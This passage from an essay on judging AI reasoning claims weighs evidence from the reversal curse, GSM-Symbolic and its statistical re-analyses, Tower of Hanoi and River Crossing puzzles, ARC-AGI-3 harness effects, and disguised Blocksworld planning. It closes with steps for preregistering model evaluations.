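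By this measure, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But when they answered without reasoning first, they failed to reliably recall 25% to 33% of the facts across different wordings and in both directions. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones when the models had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list.

Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have the reverse facts but fail to retrieve them. But models that stored each fact in only one direction could produce the same pattern. If "Oasis" is among the options, a model can start from the name and check whether it leads to the Boardwalk club, which is the direction it learned. Choosing correctly from a list therefore doesn't show that the model also stored a link from the club to the band.

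When the models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. Reasoning helped especially with reverse questions, and a study by Chaudhry and colleagues suggests how. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to search its own memory by reasoning, and found that it proposed possible answers and checked each against what it could recall in the forward direction, rather than retrieving the reversed fact directly. With this method, it scored well above chance on pure reversals, but its checks were unreliable, and it still did much worse than when the facts were in the prompt.

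Leading models do much better on real facts than GPT-3 did on invented ones, partly because the web states many facts in both orders. Berglund and colleagues expected this to mask the reversal curse, but they expected the curse to persist for facts that few documents mention.

### What one counterexample refutes

Marcus compares the reversal curse to a counterexample in mathematics. If someone claims that all odd numbers are prime, 3, 5 and 7 may seem to support the claim, but 9 disproves it. He thinks people are too impressed by models' successes and give "far too little regard" to their failures.

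The comparison works for a universal claim. GPT-3's near-total failure with the invented celebrities refuted the claim that a model can use whatever it has learned in any direction, and no number of successes elsewhere could restore it. The failure also counts strongly against the idea that training on a sentence gives a model a single record of the fact, which it can retrieve starting from either end. But the claim that models can reason is not universal. It is more like the claim that some odd numbers are prime, which is true even though 9 is not prime.

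The likelihood-ratio rule leads to the same conclusion. If training never creates a link from the description to the name, a model will fail the reverse question whether or not it can infer that B is A from "A is B". One-way storage is then an obstacle with a rate *e* close to 1, so a failure hardly changes the odds that the model can make the inference. Stating the fact in the prompt removes the obstacle, and models then pass. The failure is therefore weak evidence about a model's competence at reversing a stated fact, but strong evidence about what it can do with a fact it has seen only in training.

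That limitation matters most for facts that few documents state, as one of the researchers said in reply to Gwern's Approximator's Counter. Putting one of those documents in the prompt would probably avoid the problem.

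## What altered problems showed

If an altered problem is no harder than the original, a model with a general method should do about as well on both. A lower score on the altered problem then suggests that the model relied on having seen the original or very similar problems.

This inference holds only if the drop is larger than chance would produce and the altered problem is no harder than the original for a system that has the ability. The second condition is easy to get wrong. Ullman's altered theory-of-mind stories, for example, turned out to be harder for people too.

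### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), by a team mostly at Apple. The researchers took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and turned each into a template by replacing the names and numbers with blanks. They set rules for what could fill the blanks, such as that a division must come out whole. They filled each template 50 times to make 5,000 questions, then tested 25 models on them, always giving eight worked examples before the question.

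GSM-Symbolic made math word problems harder by adding clauses. In one problem, the price per minute of a phone call drops after 10 minutes. The harder version adds another drop after 25 minutes and a discount on bills over $10. The paper also added clauses that sound relevant but should not affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

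| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

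Changing the numbers in a problem lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that current language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data.

The paper's own results fit that hypothesis poorly for the strongest models. GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points when the names and numbers changed, and o1-preview did as well with two extra clauses as without them. The evidence against those models therefore comes almost entirely from the problems with irrelevant clauses.

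### Whether the drops were larger than chance

In the ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov checked the statistics. Their main point is that 100 original questions is a small sample. Gemma2-9B got 87 of them right, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 79% to 92%. Its average on the altered questions, 79.1%, is just inside that range. If leaked answers caused the whole drop, the earlier formula gives a leak rate *c* of 0.38, but the uncertainty in the original score allows anything from 0 to about 0.63.

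When Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately, 21 of the 25 showed no significant change between the original questions and the versions with new names and numbers. Three did worse and one did better. Two of those four results may be clerical errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues list the same scores on the altered questions for Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version, down to the second decimal of the spread, although the two scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The same is true of Llama3-8B, the model that seemed to improve. Two different models are unlikely to match so closely, so someone probably copied the figures from one row to the other.

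A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, because 100 questions are too few to detect a loss of a few points. Ivanova and colleagues therefore also analyzed seven models together, each from a different family. As a group, the models did worse on the altered questions than on the originals (one-sided p = 0.023 using the largest model from each family, and 0.039 using the smallest). The researchers call this weak evidence of a decline.

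They also rejected an argument based on the spread of the scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found it notable that Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores on the 50 sets of altered questions were more than 12 points apart. But if a model has a 79.1% chance of answering any question correctly, chance alone will give its scores on sets of 100 questions a standard deviation of √(0.791 × 0.209 / 100), or about 4.1 points. The standard deviation of Gemma2-9B's scores was smaller, at 3.0 points.

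In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a question should answer it correctly whatever names it contains, so even a little variation is evidence against understanding. They recognize that people make slips too, but believe such slips are extremely rare on simple questions when people can write out their work. They did not test this on pupils. Without human scores on the same questions, nobody can say how much variation is compatible with understanding.

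Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and kept the answer to every question, so they could compare each model's answers to an altered question and its original. This removes the noise from some questions being harder than others. Scores changed significantly for eight of the 20 models. If the alterations had made no difference, about one model in 20 would have shown a significant change by chance, so at least some of the drops are real.

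### What lay behind the real drops

The altered questions had larger numbers than the originals. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, the original question has 62 toys, but the template allows only 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how well Phi-3.5-mini adds numbers of different lengths. They estimated that it would get all three sums in this problem right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original, and 82.1% with the template's numbers. That 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on GSM-Symbolic as a whole, although one template may not represent the rest. For Llama3-8B, the same calculation gave a gap of only 0.8 points.

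Mirzadeh and colleagues anticipated this objection but thought arithmetic was too reliable to matter. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9B's solutions and found 98.9% correct on the original questions and 98.3% on the altered ones. But this small difference compounds over several calculations. If a problem takes four, it would account for about 2 of the 8 points the model lost, so arithmetic probably explains some of the drop, but not most of it.

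Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers were larger across the whole set. After they allowed for this, four of the eight significant changes were no longer significant. They then changed the format of the worked examples to see what each model had trouble with.

Phi-2's drop persisted when it solved the problems in words but disappeared when it wrote a short program for a computer to run, which suggests that arithmetic errors caused the drop. Gemma-2B's drop disappeared when the examples began with a list of the given quantities, so the model may have been matching numbers to the wrong quantities. Llama3-8B often returned no answer when the examples had an unfamiliar format, possibly because it could not follow the format and solve the problem at the same time.

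Larger numbers could not explain the two remaining drops, those of Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B. Długosz and colleagues attribute them to patterns learned in training, but they inferred this by elimination. Both drops disappeared when the worked examples were in any other format, so the models may only have been sensitive to the format. All 20 models were also old and small, with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

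### Clauses that should not matter

Ivanova and colleagues found that the irrelevant clauses significantly lowered performance in all 25 models, so noise cannot explain the effect. The dispute is about whether the clauses really were irrelevant.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested this in March 2026. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so the project had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses in the same style. With these added, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and an August 2024 version of GPT-4o fell about as much as those of the models in the original study. GPT-5.5 then rejected clauses that it judged could reasonably affect the answer, such as one saying that officials had reviewed three of a basketball player's shots and counted them as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers. This left only 117 of the 945 clauses. On those, the models lost between 0 and 2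 points, and none of the losses was significant.

GPT-4o failed with the unfiltered clauses but coped with the filtered ones, so progress since 2024 cannot explain its result. The model seems to have treated ambiguous clauses as information it was meant to use. A pupil might do the same, since maths teachers usually mention a number for a reason.

However, the filter may have kept the clauses that are easy for any model to ignore, such as a discount on orders larger than the one in the question. Claude Opus also judged the clauses and would have kept 36%, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, so the two often disagreed about which were ambiguous. The drop was close to zero with either judge's filtering, which makes the result more convincing.

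Ambiguity also does not explain every failure in the original study. One question asked how much Liam should pay now for some school supplies, and mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview used last year's prices to calculate the total. In another experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight worked examples in which the correct solution ignored such a clause. Llama3-8B did no better with these examples, which should have helped if it had only misjudged what the questioner wanted. The original result is therefore fair evidence of a weakness in some 2024 models, but weak evidence about Claude Opus 4.6.

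### How many sisters Alice's brother has

A much shorter question meets both conditions better than GSM-Symbolic does. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) told models that Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers changed only the two numbers and never went above 7, so the arithmetic stayed trivial.

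GPT-4 answered four versions of the question, 60 times each, with several styles of prompt. It was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another. With that many attempts, luck can't explain the difference.

To rule out simpler obstacles, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the opening sentence and changed the question. Working out how many girls there are in total requires the same sum, M + 1, and recognizing that Alice is a girl. Models answered this and two similar control questions reliably, whatever the numbers. They could read the sentence, do the sum and handle the family relations, but they did not reliably combine these steps in the original question. This is strong evidence that GPT-4 had no dependable method for the original question, and that its success on one version did not reliably predict success on the others.

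The reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had better average scores, but their scores also varied widely between versions of such problems. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a newer model's success on the published questions would prove little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on versions published before its release than on later ones, and Llama 3.1 8B failed the questions at first but solved them after training on examples of them.

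### Invented alphabets and other number bases

In the dispute over letter puzzles, Lewis and Mitchell tested people and models on puzzles with invented alphabets. The change kept the difficulty about the same for people but perhaps not for models, which Millière and Rathkopf note are less reliable at counting. A human score can therefore show that an altered puzzle is fair to people without showing that it still measures the same ability in a machine.

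When Webb's group let a model use a program to count, the model could solve the problems with invented alphabets. It still had to work out which change the example showed and tell the program to apply it, so this is good evidence that it had not failed earlier because it couldn't see the analogy.

Lewis and Mitchell can still argue that the models' ability is narrower than a person's, since people solved the puzzles without a program. Nor do the results rule out the view of Webb's group that GPT-3's original success was real analogical reasoning. A useful further test would state which letter follows each letter in the invented alphabet, so that models didn't need to count. If they still did much worse than people, trouble with counting would no longer be a good explanation.

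Arithmetic in an unfamiliar base raises the same problem. In base 9, the digits stop at 8, so 27 + 62 makes 100. Wu and colleagues reported in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) that GPT-4 was much worse at such sums than at ordinary ones, though still better than chance. The drop shows that GPT-4's skill depended heavily on the usual base, but not that it had only memorized sums, because most adults who understand number bases would also make more mistakes in base 9.

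### The Illusion of Thinking

Another Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), altered problems by making them longer. It used four puzzles that can be enlarged without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping coloured checkers and restacking blocks.

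Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on puzzles, using a program to check every move. All the models solved small puzzles but almost no puzzles beyond a certain size. As the puzzles neared that size, the models began to write less, although most of their token budget remained. When the prompt included the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at about the same size. The researchers suggest that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

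A longer puzzle is harder, so a lower score alone proves little. The more interesting evidence is that the scores collapsed suddenly and the algorithm did not help.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, attributes the failures to the test. Its first objection is that models cut their answers short. At about ten tokens per move, a budget of 64,000 tokens has room for 12 disks, but most models collapsed before nine, so Lawsen accepts that the limit itself was not the cause. In one transcript, a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

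Lawsen also notes that tiny error rates add up over a long answer. A model that gets 99.99% of tokens right has only a 37% chance of writing 10,000 without a mistake. But a constant error rate does not fit the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means it solved 95% of these puzzles, the same error rate per move would let it solve about 66% (0.95^(255/31)) of eight-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves. Claude's reasoning almost never contained a correct solution for eight disks, so either its error rate rose with the length of the puzzle or it gave up.

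When Lawsen asked several models for a program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they almost always wrote a correct one, though the number of trials was small. This shows that they could state the algorithm, but they may have recalled it, since the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses. The result does not contradict the original study, in which models given the algorithm failed to carry it out step by step. A programmer would care mostly about whether a model can write the program, while someone who needs a model to follow a long procedure without tools would care about whether it can carry out the steps.

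The objection to River Crossing is stronger because the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. The original study still marked models as failing these cases, and those failures are not evidence of how well the models reason. But the models had already failed with three pairs and a boat that holds two, which has a solution in 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually broke a rule after about four moves.

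*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reran both puzzles with corrections. Given only solvable versions of River Crossing, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. A solvable puzzle of that size needs a boat that holds at least four people, which makes a simple routine possible. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. The number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty, because three pairs with a two-person boat need more planning than a hundred pairs with a four-person boat.

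The corrections helped less with the Tower of Hanoi. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* had models work through the solution a few moves at a time, which removes most of the pressure to shorten the answer, but they still had trouble at around eight disks. The collapse therefore seems to reflect a real limit on how long these models could follow a procedure accurately without tools. It is not good evidence that they could not reason at all, since they carried out dozens of moves correctly on smaller puzzles.

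### Harder alterations and wrong answer keys

Some testers deliberately make the altered problems harder. For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang and colleagues took 279 of the hardest problems in a collection of competition maths and wrote two new versions of each, a simple one that the original method still solves and a hard one that it doesn't. On the hard versions, o1-mini lost about 16 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13.

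The researchers found errors in which a model applied the old method to the new problem, which clearly shows that it relied on familiarity with the original. But the new problems also need harder mathematics, so even a model with no memory of the originals would score somewhat lower on them. The drop in scores therefore overstates how much these models relied on familiar problems.

A low score can also come from mistakes in the test, as with the faulty tests in SWE-bench. Researchers at MIT rechecked GSM8K and released a corrected version, GSM8K-Platinum, in 2025. On the original test, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning each made 45 apparent errors. On the corrected test, Llama made 17 and Claude made 2. Bad questions and wrong answers in the key accounted for nearly all of Claude's apparent errors and hid a large difference between the models.

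### Sorting the drops by cause

The same kind of alteration can lower scores for different reasons, so each drop needs its own diagnosis.

| Cause | Where it probably applies | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on familiar items | GPT-4 on Alice's brother; perhaps Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B on GSM-Symbolic | The numbers stayed easy or did not explain the drop |
| Harder items | Extra clauses in GSM-Symbolic; hard versions in MATH-Perturb; longer Tower of Hanoi puzzles | The new problem needs more steps or a different method |
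| Obstacle outside the ability | Counting in invented alphabets; arithmetic for Phi-2 | The model succeeds when a program does that part |
| Faulty scoring or unclear questions | River Crossing with six or more pairs; many "irrelevant" clauses; errors in GSM8K | No correct answer exists, or several are defensible |
| Noise | Many of the small changes on GSM-Symbolic | The change is within the range that chance would produce |

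Only reliance on familiar items counts directly against a model's earlier success. The other causes can still matter to users, since a model that adds badly will give them wrong answers. Telling the causes apart requires the questions and individual answers as well as the average scores. Because Apple did not release its questions with irrelevant clauses, nobody outside the company can work out how many of GPT-4o's 32 lost points came from bad reasoning rather than ambiguous wording.

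## Whether a failure marks one model or the whole approach

GPT-4 had no dependable method for answering the question about Alice's brother. A critic might conclude that GPT-4 lacked an ability, or that no system built in the same way can have it. The second conclusion is much stronger, because it implies that GPT-4's successors will fail too.

The failure alone doesn't show whether the fault lies in the model or in the approach. GPT-4 would be equally likely to fail whether its approach could never produce the ability or could produce it but had not yet done so. The likelihood ratio between these two possibilities is therefore 1, and only the performance of successors can distinguish them.

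Each failure by a successor model adds only a little evidence that the whole approach can't work. Suppose someone thinks the approach is equally likely to be workable or not, and that a workable approach has a 30% chance of producing the ability in each new generation. After three more generations fail, she should put the probability that the approach can't work at 1/(1 + 0.7³), or about 74%. One genuine success by a system of the same kind would reduce that probability to zero. Some failures last, and the reversal curse has persisted in a weaker form, but others disappear within months.

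### ARC-AGI from 2025 to 2026

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the second test has the same format as the first but requires more steps of reasoning, so people need about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30.

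In May 2025, the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2 was 3.0%. By December, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. It would have been wrong to conclude from the first scores that such systems could never do these puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, still put large language models below 20%, which was out of date unless the figure was meant to exclude reasoning models. The survey also took the language models' weak results on interactive tests to suggest "fundamental gaps" in how they explore.

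ARC-AGI-3, released that same month, is a test made up of small interactive games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few controls but no instructions, so it must discover the rules and the goal by playing. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at release, 0.50%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, as a critic of the whole approach would have predicted. Then GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in early July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

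These scores depend on how many moves a player uses, so they are not pass rates. The score for each finished level is the ratio of human moves to the player's moves, squared, so a player that takes twice as many moves as people earns 25%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total. A model would score 0.50% if it finished only the first level of every game, using about 3.7 times as many moves as people. Random play sometimes gets through that level, so Opus 4.6 had failed at nearly everything the test was meant to measure.

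The scoring also makes the gap between models and people look larger than it is. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

### Astra's 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores on the same private games under two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and it uses compaction, which summarizes a long history instead of deleting the oldest part.

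| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol had used the standard harness. When both models use the standard harness, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%. TNW also notes that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

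The headline goes too far, though, because the adapter only gives Astra back its own earlier reasoning, and Astra still plays the games. Losing that reasoning is an auxiliary factor if the claim is that Astra can master unfamiliar games, so 99.9% is the better guide. The right figure is 62.7% for the claim that Astra can do so with only its own notes, as ARC Prize thinks a future human-level system should.

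Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the harsher criticism that Astra's record scores rely on "heavy prompt optimization". But nothing in ARC Prize's description of the adapter suggests that it gives advice about the games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. By November, ARC Prize also listed scores above 97% for models from Google and Anthropic, though its table doesn't name the harness.

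### Testing the same model again

OpenAI had already used these settings to investigate an earlier failure. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a new test of GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

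Because the score squares efficiency, a model could nearly triple its score by finishing the same levels in about 59% of the moves. But Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness. This is good evidence that the test conditions caused part of Sol's failure, although OpenAI was testing its own model.

Astra's success shows that a later system could play the games, but not whether Opus 4.6 could have played them under better conditions. Only a retest of Opus 4.6 under those conditions could settle that.

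Even a retest can mislead if the new conditions supply the missing ability. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses for a few of the public games. With one harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game, up from 0% without it, but on another game it scored 0% both with and without the harness. The first result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and use the controls. It is weaker evidence that the model could have found a strategy itself, because the researchers had written strategies into the harness.

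### Broad ability or training for each test

The rising scores refute the claim that systems like these can't do ARC puzzles or games, but they don't show how general the new ability is. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which is what we would expect if training had extended a narrow ability to one kind of task but not yet to the next.

*ARC-AGI-3* explains how this could happen even when the test puzzles stay private. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles in the same format, then check the solutions with a program and train the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of these puzzles, a private puzzle will probably resemble one the model has practised. ARC Prize believes this happened with the first two tests, whether or not developers intended it.

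ARC puzzles represent colours as numbers. The prompt given to Gemini 3 Deep Think mentioned neither ARC nor this colour code, yet in its reasoning the model called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", as ARC does. This strongly suggests that Gemini had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how many points that training added to the model's score.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a much smaller model, with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data alone. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. So with practice in the format, a narrow system can do well on the first test, but most of its skill doesn't carry over to the second.

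The low opening scores support this reading less than they seem to. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), an important characteristic of the puzzles is that they remain hard for AI and easy for people. Designers who want such a test will look for tasks that current models fail, which partly explains a score near zero at launch. Such a score shows that people can do some things that models can't, but not how common those things are. Sol's low score on the games also reflects the lost reasoning and the harsh scoring.

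Astra is harder to explain as a narrow system. ARC Prize designed the private games to differ from the public ones. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. OpenAI may still have trained it on many similar games, and outsiders can't check without the training data. A better test would give Astra a new kind of task with no further training, and the designers would choose that task before seeing which tasks models fail.

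ARC Prize calls Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but does not call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, written before Astra's release, similarly held that there is no AGI until models have saturated every version of ARC-AGI, and perhaps not even then. This position is consistent if saturating the benchmarks is necessary but not sufficient for AGI. Someone who holds it should say what further evidence would be enough.

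### Blocksworld under other names

Planning tests provide a longer record of the same dispute. In Blocksworld, the solver reads how some blocks are stacked and must list the moves that put them in a required arrangement. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports how a range of models did on 600 problems with three to five blocks.

They also used Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version with the same logic but different words. *PlanBench* (2022), which introduced the tests, lets a model "attack" an object only if "Province", "Planet" and "Harmony" are true, and "Pain" is true afterwards. "Attack" here means picking up a block, which is allowed if the block is clear and on the table and the hand is empty. Afterwards, the hand is holding the block.

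The best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but no ordinary model solved even 5% of the disguised ones. In case the strange words were the obstacle, the researchers included the translation in the prompt. GPT-4 still solved only 10%, which is fair evidence that vocabulary wasn't its only problem.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, did much better. In September 2024, it solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The researchers then made a new disguise from random strings, in case the first had leaked into the model's training data, and o1-preview solved 37.3% of those problems. On 110 larger plain problems, with 6 to 20 blocks, it solved 23.6%. This early version seemed to have a limit on how long it could reason, which may explain some of those failures.

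In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested newer models on 360 new problems of eight kinds, most of them much harder. Some Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks. The models worked without tools, and a program checked their plans.

| System | Plain problems solved | Disguised problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
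| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

New problems rule out recall of exact answers, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning showed that it recognized four of the eight kinds of disguised problem, including Blocksworld, from their structure. Disguising the problems reduced the number it solved by a net seven among those four kinds and by seven among the four it never recognized. Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to explain its success.

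Results still vary between models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without help, averaged 97% on four sets of PlanBench problems, including Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5.4 did much worse without help than with the paper's planning method. Corrêa and colleagues warn that language models use far more computation than conventional planners, which solve many of these problems in seconds on one processor.

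Corrêa and colleagues write that the latest models overturn the conclusion that language models can't plan. These models do show that the conclusion was wrong about what language models could become, but GPT-4's failures on small disguised problems are still good evidence about GPT-4's own ability.

### Whether reasoning models are the same kind of system

Valmeekam and colleagues had argued that "standard" language models answer by approximate retrieval and are unlikely to acquire the reasoning that planning requires. They classed o1 as a large reasoning model, "fundamentally different in nature" from its predecessors, and did not treat it as a counterexample to their view. They guessed that OpenAI had started with a language model, rewarded useful chains of reasoning in training, and let the model use more computation on some problems than on others.

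The distinction between the old and new categories rests on how developers train and run a model, so someone could establish which category a model belongs to before seeing its score. That makes it better than putting each success into a new category, which a critic could do to protect any claim about an approach. OpenAI had also presented o1 as the start of a new series. Models in the old category continued to do badly. GPT-4.1, which came out after o1 but doesn't reason at length before answering, solved none of the disguised problems. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that, as of March 2026, the latest base models still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1.

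But o1 and its successors are still language models in the usual sense. Their results refute the claim that no system built on a language model can plan, but not the narrower claim that a language model without training in reasoning plans poorly. Someone who heard only "language models can't plan" in 2024 would have been badly misled about what AI companies would be selling two years later.

### Scoring dated predictions

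A prediction made before the result is harder to reinterpret afterwards, but anyone can make the other side look bad by choosing only its worst guesses. One fair rule is to count any claim about planning or ARC-AGI if a named person or group made it before it was tested and the result could have contradicted it. The table applies this rule to claims from both sides.

| Who and when | Claim | Later evidence | Verdict |
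|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics: Valmeekam and colleagues, September 2024 | Standard language models are unlikely to be able to plan | GPT-4.1 solved 20 of 360 plain problems and no disguised ones | Hit so far |
| Sceptics: ARC Prize, before March 2026 | AI will remain less efficient than people in its use of moves | Astra used 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline, on average | Miss |
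| Optimists: OpenAI, September 2024 | o1 can recognize problems with no solution | o1-preview recognized 27 of 100 in plain Blocksworld | Miss |
| Optimists: OpenAI, July 2026 | Harness settings explain much of its models' trouble with ARC-AGI-3 | Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with the adapter | Hit |
| Optimists: Greg Brockman of OpenAI, September 2026 | In a couple of years, people will say that AGI was created at about this time | None yet | Open |

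One hit and one miss on each side can't show who forecasts better. The comparison is also uneven, because OpenAI's two settled claims concerned models it already had, while the sceptics were predicting what later models would do. A better comparison would need long-range forecasts by optimists that can already be checked. ARC Prize deserves some credit for reporting its own miss when it published Astra's results.

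Chollet's broader claims don't meet the rule. In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Afifi-Sabet reports his view that language models are a dead end on the way to AGI. Afifi-Sabet adds that none has come close to hitting the mark on ARC-AGI, but ARC Prize's own table contradicts this. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his related view that merely making models larger has run its course. Base models' poor scores on ARC-AGI-1 fit the claim about scaling. To test the claim that language models are a dead end, he would have to name a task, a date and the features that make a system a language model.

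## Weighing a new result step by step

In most of the cases so far, testers found the leaks, wrong answer keys and cut-off answers only after somebody had announced a conclusion. The likelihood-ratio rule is more useful if a tester starts applying it before she sees the result. The same six steps work for a pass and for a failure:

1. State the claim, including the task, the conditions, and whether the system can do the task once, usually does it, or has a general method for it.
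2. Before running the test, write down how a pass and a failure would each change the odds of the claim.
3. List the other explanations for each outcome.
4. Run the check that best separates those explanations.
5. Multiply the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, using the leak rate *c* and the obstacle rate *e* that the checks support.
6. Record the resulting probability, along with a prediction that later events can settle.

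### Committing before the result

A tester who writes the plan first can see whether the test is worth running and how large it must be. By Kaur's formula, a safety tester needs 458 prompts for a run without harmful answers to shift the odds tenfold in favour of a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1%.

Researchers can commit to a plan by preregistering it, which means depositing a dated copy before they collect data, and some now do this when they test models. For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers locked their predictions, prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts before testing Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their rules did not let them edit the locked file, even if they later found a flaw in it. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) followed a stricter rule, under which one recorded departure from the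 plan reduced every claim in a study to "descriptive only".

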